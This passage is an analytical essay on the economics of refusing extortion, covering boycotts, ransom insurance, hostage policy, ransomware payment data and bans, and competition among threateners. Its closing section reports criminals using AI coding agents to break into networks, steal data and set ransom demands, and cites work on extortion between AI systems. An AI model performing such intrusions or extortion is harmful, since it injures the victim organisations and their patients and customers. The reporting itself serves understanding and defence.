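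This is a much easier problem than the one in the table, because once everyone believes a promise to refuse together, keeping it is in everyone's interest. But the promise is fragile, because if Alice could press twice, twenty refusers would each lose $1,000 on average, the same as if they paid.

Alice can also defeat the boycott by threatening just one press of the button, if she publishes a list of the targets and commits to punishing the refuser nearest the top. The first person on the list is then certain to be harmed if he refuses, whatever the others do, so he pays. The second person can foresee this and knows she will be harmed if she refuses, so she pays too. The same reasoning applies down the list, so all twenty pay and Alice never presses the button.

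The targets can answer this by agreeing to share the loss. If all twenty refuse and each contributes $500 to cover the $10,000, everyone does better than by paying, including the person at the top of the list. But they have to contribute after Alice has used her only press, when the money helps only the victim. The others will then be tempted not to follow through, just as a threatener is after a refusal. Such an agreement therefore works best among people who will need each other again, or who have set the money aside beforehand.

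### Medieval merchants and Sicilian shopkeepers

*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) examines how medieval merchants protected themselves from foreign rulers. A ruler earned taxes from visiting merchants but could also seize their goods. If he robbed one merchant, that merchant could stay away, but when trade was large, losing one visitor hardly mattered. Merchants could deter him only if many of them stayed away together.

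A boycott gives merchants a strong reason to break it, because once most of them have left, the few who return can make unusually high profits and the ruler gains by offering them good terms. In the model, merchants therefore need an organisation that tells them when to stay away and punishes members who disobey. Greif and colleagues argue that merchant guilds did both. When the Hansa, a league of German trading towns, boycotted Bruges in 1358, it threatened to expel any town that broke ranks. Such a threat is fairly credible because the remaining members can take over the expelled town's trade.

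The merchants had an advantage over most victims of extortion because staying away deprived the ruler of something he already had. Shopkeepers who refuse to pay a racketeer deny him only what he hoped to get, and he can still burn their shops. The historical cases illustrate a theory, so they are better evidence that organised boycotts can work than that they usually do.

The Addiopizzo ("goodbye protection money") movement in Palermo is closer to the racketeer case. In 1991 the Sicilian mafia killed Libero Grassi, a clothing manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay and had received little support from other businesses. In 2004 a group of young people put up stickers saying that a people who pay protection money have no dignity. The movement they founded publishes the names of businesses that refuse to pay and asks shoppers to buy from them. It started with about a hundred businesses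 and later grew to around a thousand.

The list makes businesses that refuse less isolated than Grassi was, and the extra customers reward each business directly, which reduces the free-rider problem. The list may also help racketeers recognise refusers and leave them alone. A sign in the window is normally too easy to copy to be good evidence of refusal, but Addiopizzo checks the businesses that apply, so a shop that still pays protection money cannot simply put one up.

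It is much harder to say how much the movement has reduced extortion. Businesses choose whether to join, and joining is safest for those the mafia never approached. Police also arrested several of Palermo's most important mafia bosses in the same period, which would have made refusal safer anyway. Most of the city's businesses are not on the list, so racketeers can avoid those that are and still collect from the rest.

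### What insurers pay for

In the example where Bob's refusal deters thirty threats, the other nineteen targets could give him the $7,500 he lacks. Each would contribute about $395 and still be about $1,105 better off. Insurance could arrange this in advance, but the effect depends on what the policy covers:

- If it covers only the payment, paying is free for Bob and he pays.
- If it covers only the harm, refusing is free for him and he refuses.
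- If it covers both, the insurer has to find either $1,000 or $10,000, so it has Bob's original problem.

An insurer that covers both and has *k* of the *m* targets as customers breaks even when refusing deters 9*m*/*k* threats. That is eighteen threats if it insures half of the targets and nine if it insures all of them. A large insurer therefore has more reason to refuse than any of its customers has, although a small one may want to settle.

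Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, argues that insurance does not discourage ransomware, because the attackers still receive their money. That is true if the policy pays the ransom. A policy that pays only for restoring systems and for lost business would discourage ransomware, though it would be more expensive for the insurer if customers would otherwise have paid small ransoms to avoid large losses.

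Kidnap insurers usually pay, but they try to keep ransoms low. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London, which dominates this market, use specialist negotiators who bargain slowly so that the kidnappers believe there is no more money. A quick and generous payment might free one hostage sooner but would raise the ransom for the next, who may be another insurer's customer. Because the insurers are few and know each other, they can agree on how to negotiate and notice when someone breaks the rules.

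Keeping ransoms low is easier to sustain than refusing to pay, because nobody has to sacrifice a hostage for the benefit of strangers. But it achieves less, since kidnappers still collect ransoms, only smaller ones, and an insurer that sells protection against kidnapping does not need kidnapping to end.

### Hostages and the nationality problem

Some governments have tried to refuse outright, and researchers disagree about the results. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) sorted countries into three groups by how often they gave in to terrorists and examined how kidnappings changed over time. They estimated that terrorists' successful negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group.

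In a 2018 review for the RAND research institute, Brian Michael Jenkins found little convincing evidence that the American policy of making no concessions deters kidnappers from taking Americans. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach, and some want publicity or revenge more than money.

These findings are compatible. If kidnappers cannot choose their victims by nationality, a government that pays a ransom encourages the kidnapping of every country's citizens, and a government that refuses protects its own citizens no more than anyone else's. This is the free-rider problem in the table, with countries in place of individuals. It would also explain why many of the governments that signed the G8 commitment against ransoms kept paying them.

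A weakness of the estimate by Brandt and colleagues is that a war can increase both kidnappings and concessions by making foreigners easy to seize. Past concessions may then predict later kidnappings even if the kidnappers learned nothing from them.

Refusing to pay ransom has led to the deaths of some hostages. In 2014 the Islamic State killed several American and British hostages after releasing other Europeans, reportedly for ransom. Even if refusal saves more people in the long run, families find it hard to accept that a relative should die for people nobody can identify.

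In 1991 Italy passed a law to stop families from paying ransoms by letting the authorities freeze the assets of a hostage's relatives. Kidnapping for ransom later became rare there, but it had peaked in the late 1970s and was already declining when the law came in. Police had also become better at finding kidnappers, and criminal groups had turned to other business such as drugs. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police and borrow the ransom money, so official figures may overstate the decline.

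Freezing assets prevents a payment, whereas a fine only punishes it. The difference matters when the threatened harm is very large. In the example with thirty deterred threats, an expected fine of more than $7,500 would make Bob refuse. But he has only $9,000 left after paying Alice, so even a fine that takes all of it works only if the chance of catching him is above 83 percent. If the authorities discover half of all payments, no fine is large enough. Prison might deter him, but few governments want to imprison victims of extortion.

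### How many ransomware victims pay

Coveware, which handles extortion cases for ransomware victims, regularly reports how many of its cases end in payment. The share fell from 23 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 percent in the second, the lowest on record, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), published by Coveware's parent company, Veeam. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, produces another estimate. The table compares Chainalysis's figures, as given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, with Coveware's annual averages.

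| Year | Coveware's cases that ended in payment | Chainalysis's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40.5% | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 37.3% | 72.2% |
| 2024 | 30.3% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | 24.0% | 28.8% |

Both series show a decline, but for the first three years they differ by a factor of about two. Coveware's series fell gradually, while most of the decline in Chainalysis's came in a single year. Neither covers a representative sample. Coveware sees only victims who hire it, and they may be better advised than most.

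Part of the decline Coveware reports may come from a change in the kind of attack, because its figures include cases in which the attackers only stole data. In the second quarter of 2026, 15 percent of those victims paid, so a shift towards data theft lowers the overall payment rate even if victims with locked files pay as often as before.

The total paid has hardly changed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. But the first count for 2024 was $813 million, slightly less than the first count for 2025, and it grew as Chainalysis identified more payments. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million.

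The totals held up because individual payments grew. The median payment tracked by Chainalysis rose by 368 percent in 2025, to nearly $60,000. In Coveware's cases, the average payment rose by 176 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million. Multiplying the average payment by the share of targets who paid gives the attackers' average income per case. It more than doubled, from about $157,000 in the first quarter to $357,000 in the second, even though the second quarter had the lowest payment rate.

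A few very large payments account for most of that jump. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes them mainly to a group called Silent Ransom, which stole confidential files from prominent law firms. The median payment halved in the same quarter, to $150,000. Still, the group's success fits the earlier point that people who refuse to give in to ordinary threats give threateners a reason to look for worse ones.

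### Whether refusal is reducing attacks

If refusals deter ransomware gangs, attacks should fall as more victims refuse to pay. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent in 2025, according to The Record, but claims are a poor measure of attacks. Gangs name victims in public to pressure them, so victims who refuse are more likely to be named. Chainalysis estimates that the share of victims who refused rose from about 36 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2025. If gangs named only those who refused, their claims would have nearly doubled with no change in the number of attacks, so a rise of 50 percent would mean that attacks had fallen by about a quarter.

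Reports to the authorities are not much more reliable. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025) shows that incidents reported to the UK's data protection regulator rose from 44 in the first quarter of 2019 to 511 in the second quarter of 2023, then fell to 160 by the third quarter of 2024. The Home Office warns that many victims never report an attack, so nobody knows how much of the rise and fall reflects changes in the number of attacks.

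There is also a theoretical reason to expect little deterrence so far. Galinkin compares a ransomware gang to someone buying lottery tickets. If an attack costs *c*, a victim's payment brings in *x*, and *p* is the chance that an attack leads to payment, the gang profits as long as

*px* > *c*.

He estimated the cost of an attack at $4,200, which covered the ransomware, access to the victim's network and a program to install the ransomware. He put the average payment between about $170,000 and $312,000, and assumed that 54 percent of attacks succeed in encrypting data. With these figures, attacks lose money only if fewer than 2.5 to 4.6 percent of victims whose data is encrypted pay. Alice, by contrast, loses money if fewer than a third of her targets pay.

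At the time, Galinkin thought that 56 percent of victims paid. He calculated that halving this to 28 percent would still leave the gang with an average profit of about $22,000 to $43,000 per attack. Chainalysis reports a payment rate of about 28 percent for 2025.

The result depends heavily on his cost estimate, which leaves out the gang's own time and the risk of arrest. If an attack cost $50,000, the break-even payment rate would be about 30 percent at the higher average payment and 54 percent at the lower one. Gangs that phone employees and walk into offices must spend far more than $4,200, so refusal may already be making some kinds of attack unprofitable. Cheap automated attacks could remain profitable at payment rates of a few percent.

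Attackers seem to have moved toward both mass attacks on medium-sized companies and expensive attacks on large ones, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). Akira, a group that attacks many medium-sized companies, demands less than most groups and gets paid more often, as we would expect if victims are more likely to pay when the demand is small relative to the threatened harm.

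### Refusal that needs no solidarity

Many ransomware victims may refuse to pay because paying has become a worse deal for them individually, so the decline in payments does not mean that they have solved the free-rider problem.

Backups are the clearest example of how refusal can become a target's best choice. If a copy of Bob's files reduced his loss from $10,000 to $800, he should refuse to pay $1,000 even if refusing deterred nobody. His refusal would still benefit other targets, but it would no longer leave him worse off. Galinkin considers off-site backups the most promising way to make ransomware unprofitable, and cites earlier work by Laszka and colleagues showing that coordinated investment in backups can deter attackers. Organisations may still buy too few backups because some of the benefit goes to others, which is a reason for governments to subsidise backups.

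Backups do not help if the threat is to publish stolen data. Attackers took data in 76 percent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. In such cases, victims' doubts about what they will get for paying seem to matter more. When police took over the systems of the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. The software company Klue reportedly had a similar experience in June 2026, when a second criminal group turned out to have samples of its customers' data after the thieves had been paid. Coveware thinks such experiences have made victims less willing to pay.

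Paying may not save much money on average either. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which organisations that paid a ransom lost $5.06 million on average, not counting the ransom, while those that refused lost $5.17 million. Paying would therefore have saved money only if the ransom was below about $110,000. The year before, the difference was $630,000. But organisations facing the worst damage probably pay more often, which would make paying look less useful than it is.

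Individual cases can look very different. Veeam describes two casino companies that ransomware gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. If both had faced the same choice, the demand-to-harm ratio would have been 0.15, not far from Bob's. Refusing would have cost $85 million more than paying, so it would have made financial sense only for a company that expected refusal to prevent at least six similar payments of its own in the future. But the companies had separate systems, and paying might not have prevented all of the disruption.

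Victims probably fall into two groups. Those with good backups, or with little to fear from publication, are better off refusing. Those who would lose far more than the ransom still face the collective problem, and attackers have good reason to look for them.

### Pledges and partial bans

In 2023, 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a government-led international group, and eight insurance bodies said in a joint statement that "relevant institutions" under their governments would not pay ransoms. The Home Office describes the statement as non-binding. It leaves private companies free to pay, so it covers only part of what attackers can earn.

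A public pledge can help if it reassures each member that the others will refuse too. It cannot do much about members who pay in secret. The criminals know who has paid, but the other members may not. Secret payments can therefore keep extortion profitable while the pledge appears to be holding, and members who honour it still suffer harm even though their refusal no longer deters the criminals.

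Some governments have passed laws instead. According to IT-Administrator's *UK*, an article in the German trade press, North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022, but the United States has no nationwide ban. Australia has required businesses to report ransom payments since May 2025 but does not forbid them. Mandatory reporting at least makes it possible to find out whether more targets are refusing to pay.

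On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by the whole public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law; the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says that the measures will go into the National Security Bill. Medium-sized and large businesses would have to report attacks. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* adds that these businesses could still pay, but would have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any payment.

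Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement did not give a timetable or say how the government would enforce the ban, although press reports mention fines. The announcement also did not mention an earlier proposal that businesses outside the ban should notify the government before paying.

The Home Office hopes that a ban on ransom payments will give the country a reputation for not paying. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72 percent of respondents to the consultation supported the ban and 60 percent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. Those are opinions about the future, and experts have been more doubtful.

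MacColl and Mott's *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* reports on a February 2025 workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Some of them pointed out that most attackers are opportunistic and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Suppose British victims make up 5 percent of a gang's victims, and 19 percent of all its victims pay. If every British victim stopped paying, the gang's overall payment rate would fall only to about 18 percent, a change that a gang attacking whoever it can would hardly notice.

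The ban could still protect the organisations it covers if gangs check who their victims are. Attackers may not learn whose network they have entered until they are inside, but they must then decide whether to spend time stealing files and negotiating. A law that covers every hospital in the country is easier for them to recognise than a single hospital's policy.

If a partial ban makes the targets it covers worthless to attack, attackers may move on to the others. Suppose twenty targets receive twenty threats a year and a ban makes five of them worthless to attack. If the attackers make as many threats as before, each of the other fifteen receives a third more. The five gain at the others' expense, and the group as a whole is no safer. The group benefits only if some attackers give up, which is why several critics think a ban would have to be much broader. MacColl, in RUSI's *Businesses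 banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), expected little from the partial ban but thought a full one might get criminals' attention. The government has said that a ban on all private companies would be disproportionate.

A payment ban that covered everyone would also increase the harm to those who cannot easily recover. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals in London, led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. The National Cyber Security Centre's *UK to lead crackdown on cyber criminals with ransomware measures* reports that an NHS organisation identified a ransomware attack as a factor in a patient's death. A ban would not cause all such harm, because systems take time to restore even after a victim pays, but it would remove an option that might shorten the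 disruption.

An exemption for emergencies would spare some of these victims, but if hospitals may pay only when lives are in danger, attackers who want money have to endanger lives. Without an exemption, the government would have to enforce the law against a hospital that paid to save its patients, and attackers may doubt that it would. Respondents to the British consultation were divided about exemptions.

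The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks. This avoids the dilemma because it reduces the harm that attackers can threaten. But the money goes mainly to organisations that the ban still allows to pay. For the hospitals and councils that must refuse, the equivalent would be money for backups before an attack and compensation afterwards, so that the taxpayers who benefit from their refusal also share the loss.

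## Whether threateners compete or coordinate

When several threateners prey on the same people, each has a reason to take more for itself, which leaves less for the others. They may all earn more if they agree on limits. Such an agreement can leave the targets better or worse off.

Sometimes a target has to pay every threatener separately, as when a truck driver passes ten checkpoints and pays at each one. In other cases the threateners are rivals for the right to collect from the same target. If two gangs fight over a street, a shopkeeper there pays whichever gang controls it. The argument that having many threateners favours refusal does not distinguish between these cases. But an agreement among threateners should lower the total that the truck driver pays, and it may well raise what the shopkeeper pays.

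### Several tolls on one road

Shleifer and Vishny argued in *Corruption* (1993) that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their agencies. If several officials can each block the same activity, each sets his bribe without considering the bribes the others lose when people give up the activity. The same reasoning applies when several people can each threaten travellers on the same road.

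Suppose merchants would make 12 trips a month on a free road, and each dollar added to the total toll reduces that number by one. A single threatener who controls the whole road earns the most by charging $6 a trip, which leaves six trips and brings in $36 a month. The table shows what happens if several threateners control different stretches and each sets the toll that earns him the most.

| Number of threateners | Toll each one charges | Total toll per trip | Trips | Total collected |
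|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $6 | 6 | $36 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | 4 | $32 |
| 5 | $2 | $10 | 2 | $20 |

Merchants pay more per trip as the number of threateners grows, yet the threateners together earn less. Suppose two threateners agree to charge $3 each, and each collects $18. If one raises his toll to $4, the number of trips falls from six to five. He then collects $20, a gain of $2, while his partner collects $15, a loss of $3. His partner has the same incentive to raise his toll. Once both charge $4, each collects only $16, and neither can do better by changing his own toll.

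Everyone on this road would therefore be better off if one threatener took it over and paid the others to leave.

Competition instead lowers tolls if merchants can choose between two roads with a different threatener on each. If one charges $6, the other can charge $5 and take all the traffic, so tolls fall towards zero unless the two agree to keep them up. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out that competition between officials can reduce bribes in this way. But this only works if the target can choose whom to pay, and victims of extortion seldom can.

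### Truck drivers in Aceh

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested the toll argument in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where a 30-year civil war ended in 2005. Local surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006 and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. The drivers knew who the surveyors were, but the officers apparently did not suspect them, because most drivers travel with an assistant. Observation seems to have been much more reliable than interviews, since drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw.

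Drivers typically paid between $0.55 and $1.10 at a checkpoint, often as a packet or two of cigarettes. If a driver did not pay, officers might chase him, beat him, delay him or write a ticket that would lose him several days' work. Officers mentioned an actual violation in fewer than one in 200 of these payments, so the payments were closer to extortion than to bribes for overlooking an offence. Illegal payments totalled about $40 per trip, which was 13 percent of the trip's cost and more than the driver and his assistant earned.

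Under the peace agreement, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 30 to two or three. The last part of the road runs through neighbouring North Sumatra, which was not affected by the withdrawal and kept about 12 checkpoints throughout. If officers there took account of what drivers paid elsewhere, they should have raised their own demands after the withdrawal.

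Olken and Barron estimate that the average payment at a checkpoint in North Sumatra rose by roughly 6 to 9 percent for every 10 percent fall in the number of checkpoints on the route. Drivers stopped at about 90 checkpoints on the two main routes out of Aceh before the withdrawal and about 18 afterwards. At unchanged prices, that would have reduced total checkpoint payments by 80 percent. On the more cautious estimate, higher demands at the remaining checkpoints cut the saving to 51 percent.

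The estimates do not show whether the officers set their demands independently. In the toll example, a single boss with five checkpoints would collect $1.20 at each. If he lost three of them, he would collect $3 at each of the other two, and the total would stay at $6. If five independent threateners were reduced to two, each would raise his toll from $2 to $4, and the total would fall from $10 to $8. Most of the estimates for North Sumatra are compatible with either pattern, partly because the two are hard to tell apart when there are many checkpoints. If the number of independent threateners in the toll example fell from 42 to 15, about the change on the Meulaboh road, the total toll would fall by only 4 percent.

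A comparison of districts within Aceh gives better evidence. As checkpoints in a district closed, the total that drivers paid there fell, but by a smaller proportion than the number of checkpoints. If a district commander had been setting prices to keep the total at its most profitable level, the total should not have fallen.

The evidence supports the theory's account of how tolls respond to each other, but not its predictions of how high they are. In the toll example, 15 independent threateners would stop 94 percent of the traffic. In Aceh, payments at checkpoints were less than 5 percent of the cost of a trip, and the trucks kept running. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may fear a political backlash that would close all the checkpoints, but they call the officers' low bargaining power a puzzle. The evidence is also limited because the sample included only firms willing to cooperate,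 and because the two routes may have recovered from the 2004 tsunami at different speeds, which could have affected what drivers were willing to pay.

A threatener's place on the road also affects how much he can take. Suppose a cargo is worth $100 on delivery and nothing if confiscated, and the driver meets two officers in turn, each of whom can get half of whatever is at stake. The second officer takes $50. The driver knows this when he reaches the first, so only $50 is at stake there and the first officer takes $25. On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by about 16 percent from the start of a trip to its end. Because the surveyors travelled in both directions, Olken and Barron could compare the same checkpoint when it came early and when it came late. They found no clear pattern on the other route, which has cities along the way where a truck might be stopping.

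Aceh is also evidence against a simple version of the claim that targets refuse when many people threaten them. Drivers there met about 20 checkpoints on an average trip and paid at nearly all of them. Refusing would have risked a beating or a day in court to save less than a dollar. There were also many drivers, so an officer had reason to punish one who refused as a warning to the others.

### Extortionists who sell a single ticket

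Some extortionists in Indonesia coordinated. At one weigh station in North Sumatra, drivers of overloaded trucks normally paid more for every extra ton. But drivers leaving Medan could buy a date-stamped coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16, hand it in at the weigh station and pay only $5.50 more, however heavy the truck was. The organisation and the attendants must have had some understanding about honouring the coupons.

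In a pilot survey of the road between Jakarta and Bandung, in Java, Olken and Barron found that most of the money extorted from drivers went in monthly payments to police officials and associated criminals, with little collected along the way. They suggest that the extortionists may have centralised collection to keep tolls from rising too high. If so, an anti-corruption campaign that removes the people at the top but leaves the collectors on the road to set their own prices could increase the total that drivers pay.

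A target may doubt that paying one extortionist will end the demands. An organisation that controls the other extortionists can promise that nobody else will ask, so a target should be willing to pay it more.

### Gangs that stop fighting

In El Salvador, two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, extort most businesses in the areas they control. Each area generally belongs to one gang, and a delivery firm cannot choose which gang to pay. A truck can often pass through an area without paying if it makes no delivery there, whereas every truck had to pay to get through the checkpoints in Aceh. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that the amount a gang demanded depended on how many other payments the truck made on its route.

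In March 2016 the gangs announced that they would stop invading each other's territory. They set up a 12-member committee to settle disputes, and one gang representative explained, "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here". Homicides in the country fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed low for years.

Brown and colleagues studied how the pact affected extortion, using the records of a large wholesale distributor. Before each delivery in gang territory, the driver met a gang member and telephoned the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang member and wrote it down. This kept drivers from inventing payments. The records cover 51,576 payments between 2012 and 2019, averaging about $8 each.

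To separate the pact's effect from other changes in 2016, such as new policing in some towns, Brown and colleagues compared payments in two groups of municipalities. In one, both gangs had been killing people in the years before the pact, which suggests that they were fighting over territory. In the other, a single gang had committed nearly all of the gang homicides, so the pact had little to change. Payments had followed similar trends in both groups before the pact, but afterwards they rose by 20 to 25 percent in the contested municipalities relative to the others. The result was similar when Brown and colleagues used the home towns of imprisoned gang members to identify contested areas, and when they accounted for the new policing.

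The changes after the pact suggest that rivalry lowers extortion, and they are much better evidence than a comparison of places at a single time. Such a comparison would have suggested the opposite, because extortion was higher where the gangs were fighting. This is probably because gangs fight hardest over the places with the most money to extort.

Brown and colleagues explain the rise in extortion with a model in which fighting a rival makes it harder to collect. A gang that no longer has to defend its borders can assign more members to watch and threaten its targets. Consistent with this, arrests of gang members for making threats increased after the pact, while arrests of other people for threats did not. The gangs collected larger amounts but did not collect more often. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for the rise, because nobody observed how the gangs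 assigned their members.

The distributor passed the extra extortion on to shops near the places where it paid, raising their delivery charges by almost as much as the payments had risen. Pharmacies in the contested areas raised drug prices by about 8 percent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses such as diabetes rose by about 9 percent. Drugs supplied by other distributors also became more expensive, which suggests the gangs had raised their demands on other firms.

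A target that can pass its payments on to customers has less reason to resist. If Bob could recover $900 of Alice's $1,000 demand from other people, paying would cost him only $100, and he should pay if he thought she was more than 1 percent likely to press the button. The people who bear most of the loss never meet the threatener and have no say in whether to refuse.

Brown and colleagues roughly calculated that the additional extortion cancelled much, and possibly all, of the benefit from fewer killings. The result depends heavily on the value placed on a life, but it is still a reason for police to be cautious about breaking up only one of two rival gangs, because that may give the other a monopoly.

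### Bandits who stay

In 1993, the economist Mancur Olson distinguished roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, from stationary bandits, who settle there and rob it regularly. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A stationary bandit does better by taking a limited share, so that people keep producing. He also has reason to keep other bandits out and even to provide things that make his victims richer, as long as he can take some of the gain.

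Suppose a village can grow 100 sacks of grain a year, and plants in proportion to the share of the crop it expects to keep. A roving bandit takes all 100 sacks, and the following year nobody plants. A bandit who settles and always takes half gets 50 sacks from the first harvest and 25 from each later one, because the village then plants only half its land. His total matches the roving bandit's in the third year and exceeds it after that. Settling is therefore better for him only if he expects to stay past the third year and no other bandit can take the grain he leaves. If he fears losing his territory next year, he should take the whole harvest now.

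Olson's contrast fits the toll example, in which merchants pay less under a single threatener than under several. It also fits the Salvadoran gangs, which preferred steady payments to violence that would frighten the trucks away. But a more secure bandit does not always take less. The Salvadoran gangs had already settled before the pact, and greater security let them collect more.

Victims are not necessarily better off with a stationary bandit than with none. In *Land Reform, the Market for Protection* (2002), Bandiera examines how the Sicilian mafia began by selling protection against thieves. Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812, and by 1860 the number of large landowners had risen from about 2,000 to 20,000. Cattle theft was common, and the whole island usually had fewer than 350 policemen. Landowners hired armed guards, including some of the most violent bandits, whose reputation scared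 others off.

Protection of this kind sends thieves to the neighbours instead of stopping them. Suppose ten landowners each lose one cow a year, worth $100, and a guard costs $60 a year. Thieves avoid guarded farms as long as an unguarded one is left, but if every farm is guarded, they steal from everybody as before. The first landowner to hire a guard saves $100 for $60. A landowner whose nine neighbours all have guards would lose all ten cows if he went without. So each landowner hires a guard whatever the others do, and each still loses a $100 cow and pays $60 as well.

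The mafia can earn even more by refusing to guard one of the ten farms. The thieves would all go there, and the other nine owners would each save a further $100, so they would pay extra to keep that farm unprotected. When the same land is divided among more owners, more people are willing to pay for a neighbour's exclusion, and Bandiera shows that the mafia's profit rises.

She tested this with an 1881 parliamentary survey covering 70 Sicilian towns. The mafia was more likely to be active where land was more divided. But the survey didn't record the mafia's profits, and the towns may have differed in other ways that attracted it, such as how much they earned from growing citrus fruit. The result is consistent with her theory but is far from a strict test of it.

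Her argument adds another way that having many targets helps a threatener. The danger that one target avoids falls on another, so other targets matter even if none of them hears what happened to the rest, unlike in the chain-store model, where they matter because they watch. The mafia also profits from other predators, so it has no reason to get rid of all the thieves. In Sicily it used the power it had gained as a protector to extort landowners itself.

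### Would rivals outbid each other with worse threats?

The most dangerous form of competition would be Baumann's "threat auction", in which rivals outbid each other with ever larger threats. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he doubts it would work, because refusing looks better as the demands add up.

Whether Baumann is right depends on what the extortionists threaten. Suppose each can destroy a different possession of Bob's, and each demands $1,000, which is all the cash Bob has. Bob can pay only one of them, and he will pay whoever threatens the possession he values most, so each has a reason to look for something worse to threaten. If all are equally likely to be paid, and those who aren't are committed to carrying out their threats at a loss of $500 each, two rivals gain $250 each on average. Three break even, and five lose $200 each. This competition should therefore discourage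 newcomers once there are three participants, or sooner if greater harm is more expensive to inflict. That supports Baumann's view, but the effect may not protect Bob if extortionists commit themselves before they know how many rivals they have.

Now suppose they all threaten to destroy the same $10,000. Paying one is pointless unless Bob pays the others too. If five committed threateners each demand $1,000, he should pay them all, because the $5,000 total is less than he would lose. If each demands $2,500, the total is $12,500, and he should refuse them all. The threateners need to keep their combined demands below $10,000, but each would like a larger share. As with the tolls, they are likely to ask for too much unless something limits their demands.

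At checkpoints in Aceh, dozens of officers made separate demands on the same drivers, and the total stayed low enough for drivers to keep paying. Having many threateners therefore does not necessarily make their threats fail, and targets do not necessarily adopt a policy of refusal.

In El Salvador, the rivals fought each other instead of competing to frighten the same delivery firm. Threats against other people seem to have increased when the rivalry ended, the opposite of what one would expect if competition made the gangs' threats worse. Both studies therefore suggest that having many threateners does not usually lead to threat auctions.

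Neither study rules them out, because the checkpoints had fixed positions and the gangs had territories, so a driver always knew whom he had to pay. Online extortionists have no territory, and several groups can hold copies of the same stolen data, as reportedly happened in the Klue case. A victim in that position cannot tell how many threateners there are, let alone satisfy them all. If he thinks there is an even chance that somebody else will publish the data anyway, paying the first group can prevent at most half of the harm he fears, so he should pay at most half of what he would have paid a single threatener he trusted.

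## Threats made by or against many AI systems

Threateners are even harder to count if they are software, because anyone who has one copy of an AI agent can run thousands. Some of the interest in threats within large populations comes from concern about conflict between AI systems. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann studies extortion because carrying out threats could do enormous harm, and several of his examples involve advanced AI. He expects a lot to depend on how common it is to refuse threats, since "threats are pointless in a population of agents who never give in" and readily punish extortionists.

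In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) calls extortion by powerful agents a "potentially disastrous cooperation failure", because carrying out a threat harms both sides. Clifton expects AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, predict each other, and alter themselves or build successors.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion among the ways AI systems could come into conflict. Some of these threats would target people, for example by revealing private information that AI surveillance had collected. Others would target the AI systems that work for people, for example by hacking a system to limit its resources. Hammond and colleagues think this kind of conflict could become "cheaper, more widespread, and perhaps also harder to detect" if attacks improve faster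 than defences.

### Cheaper attacks on more targets

There is already some evidence that AI lets one person threaten more targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code helped to break into networks, chose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the attacks hit the victims within about a month and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic, which banned the accounts, says that attacks like these would have required a team without AI. This evidence does not show how many victims paid.

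In a case from July 2026, the security company Sysdig found a ransomware attack that it named JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported the claim that this was the first ransomware attack planned and executed entirely by an AI agent. But according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim. The agent did the rest, at one point going from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described another ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. In both cases a person used AI for extortion, so neither shows an AI system deciding by itself to extort anyone.

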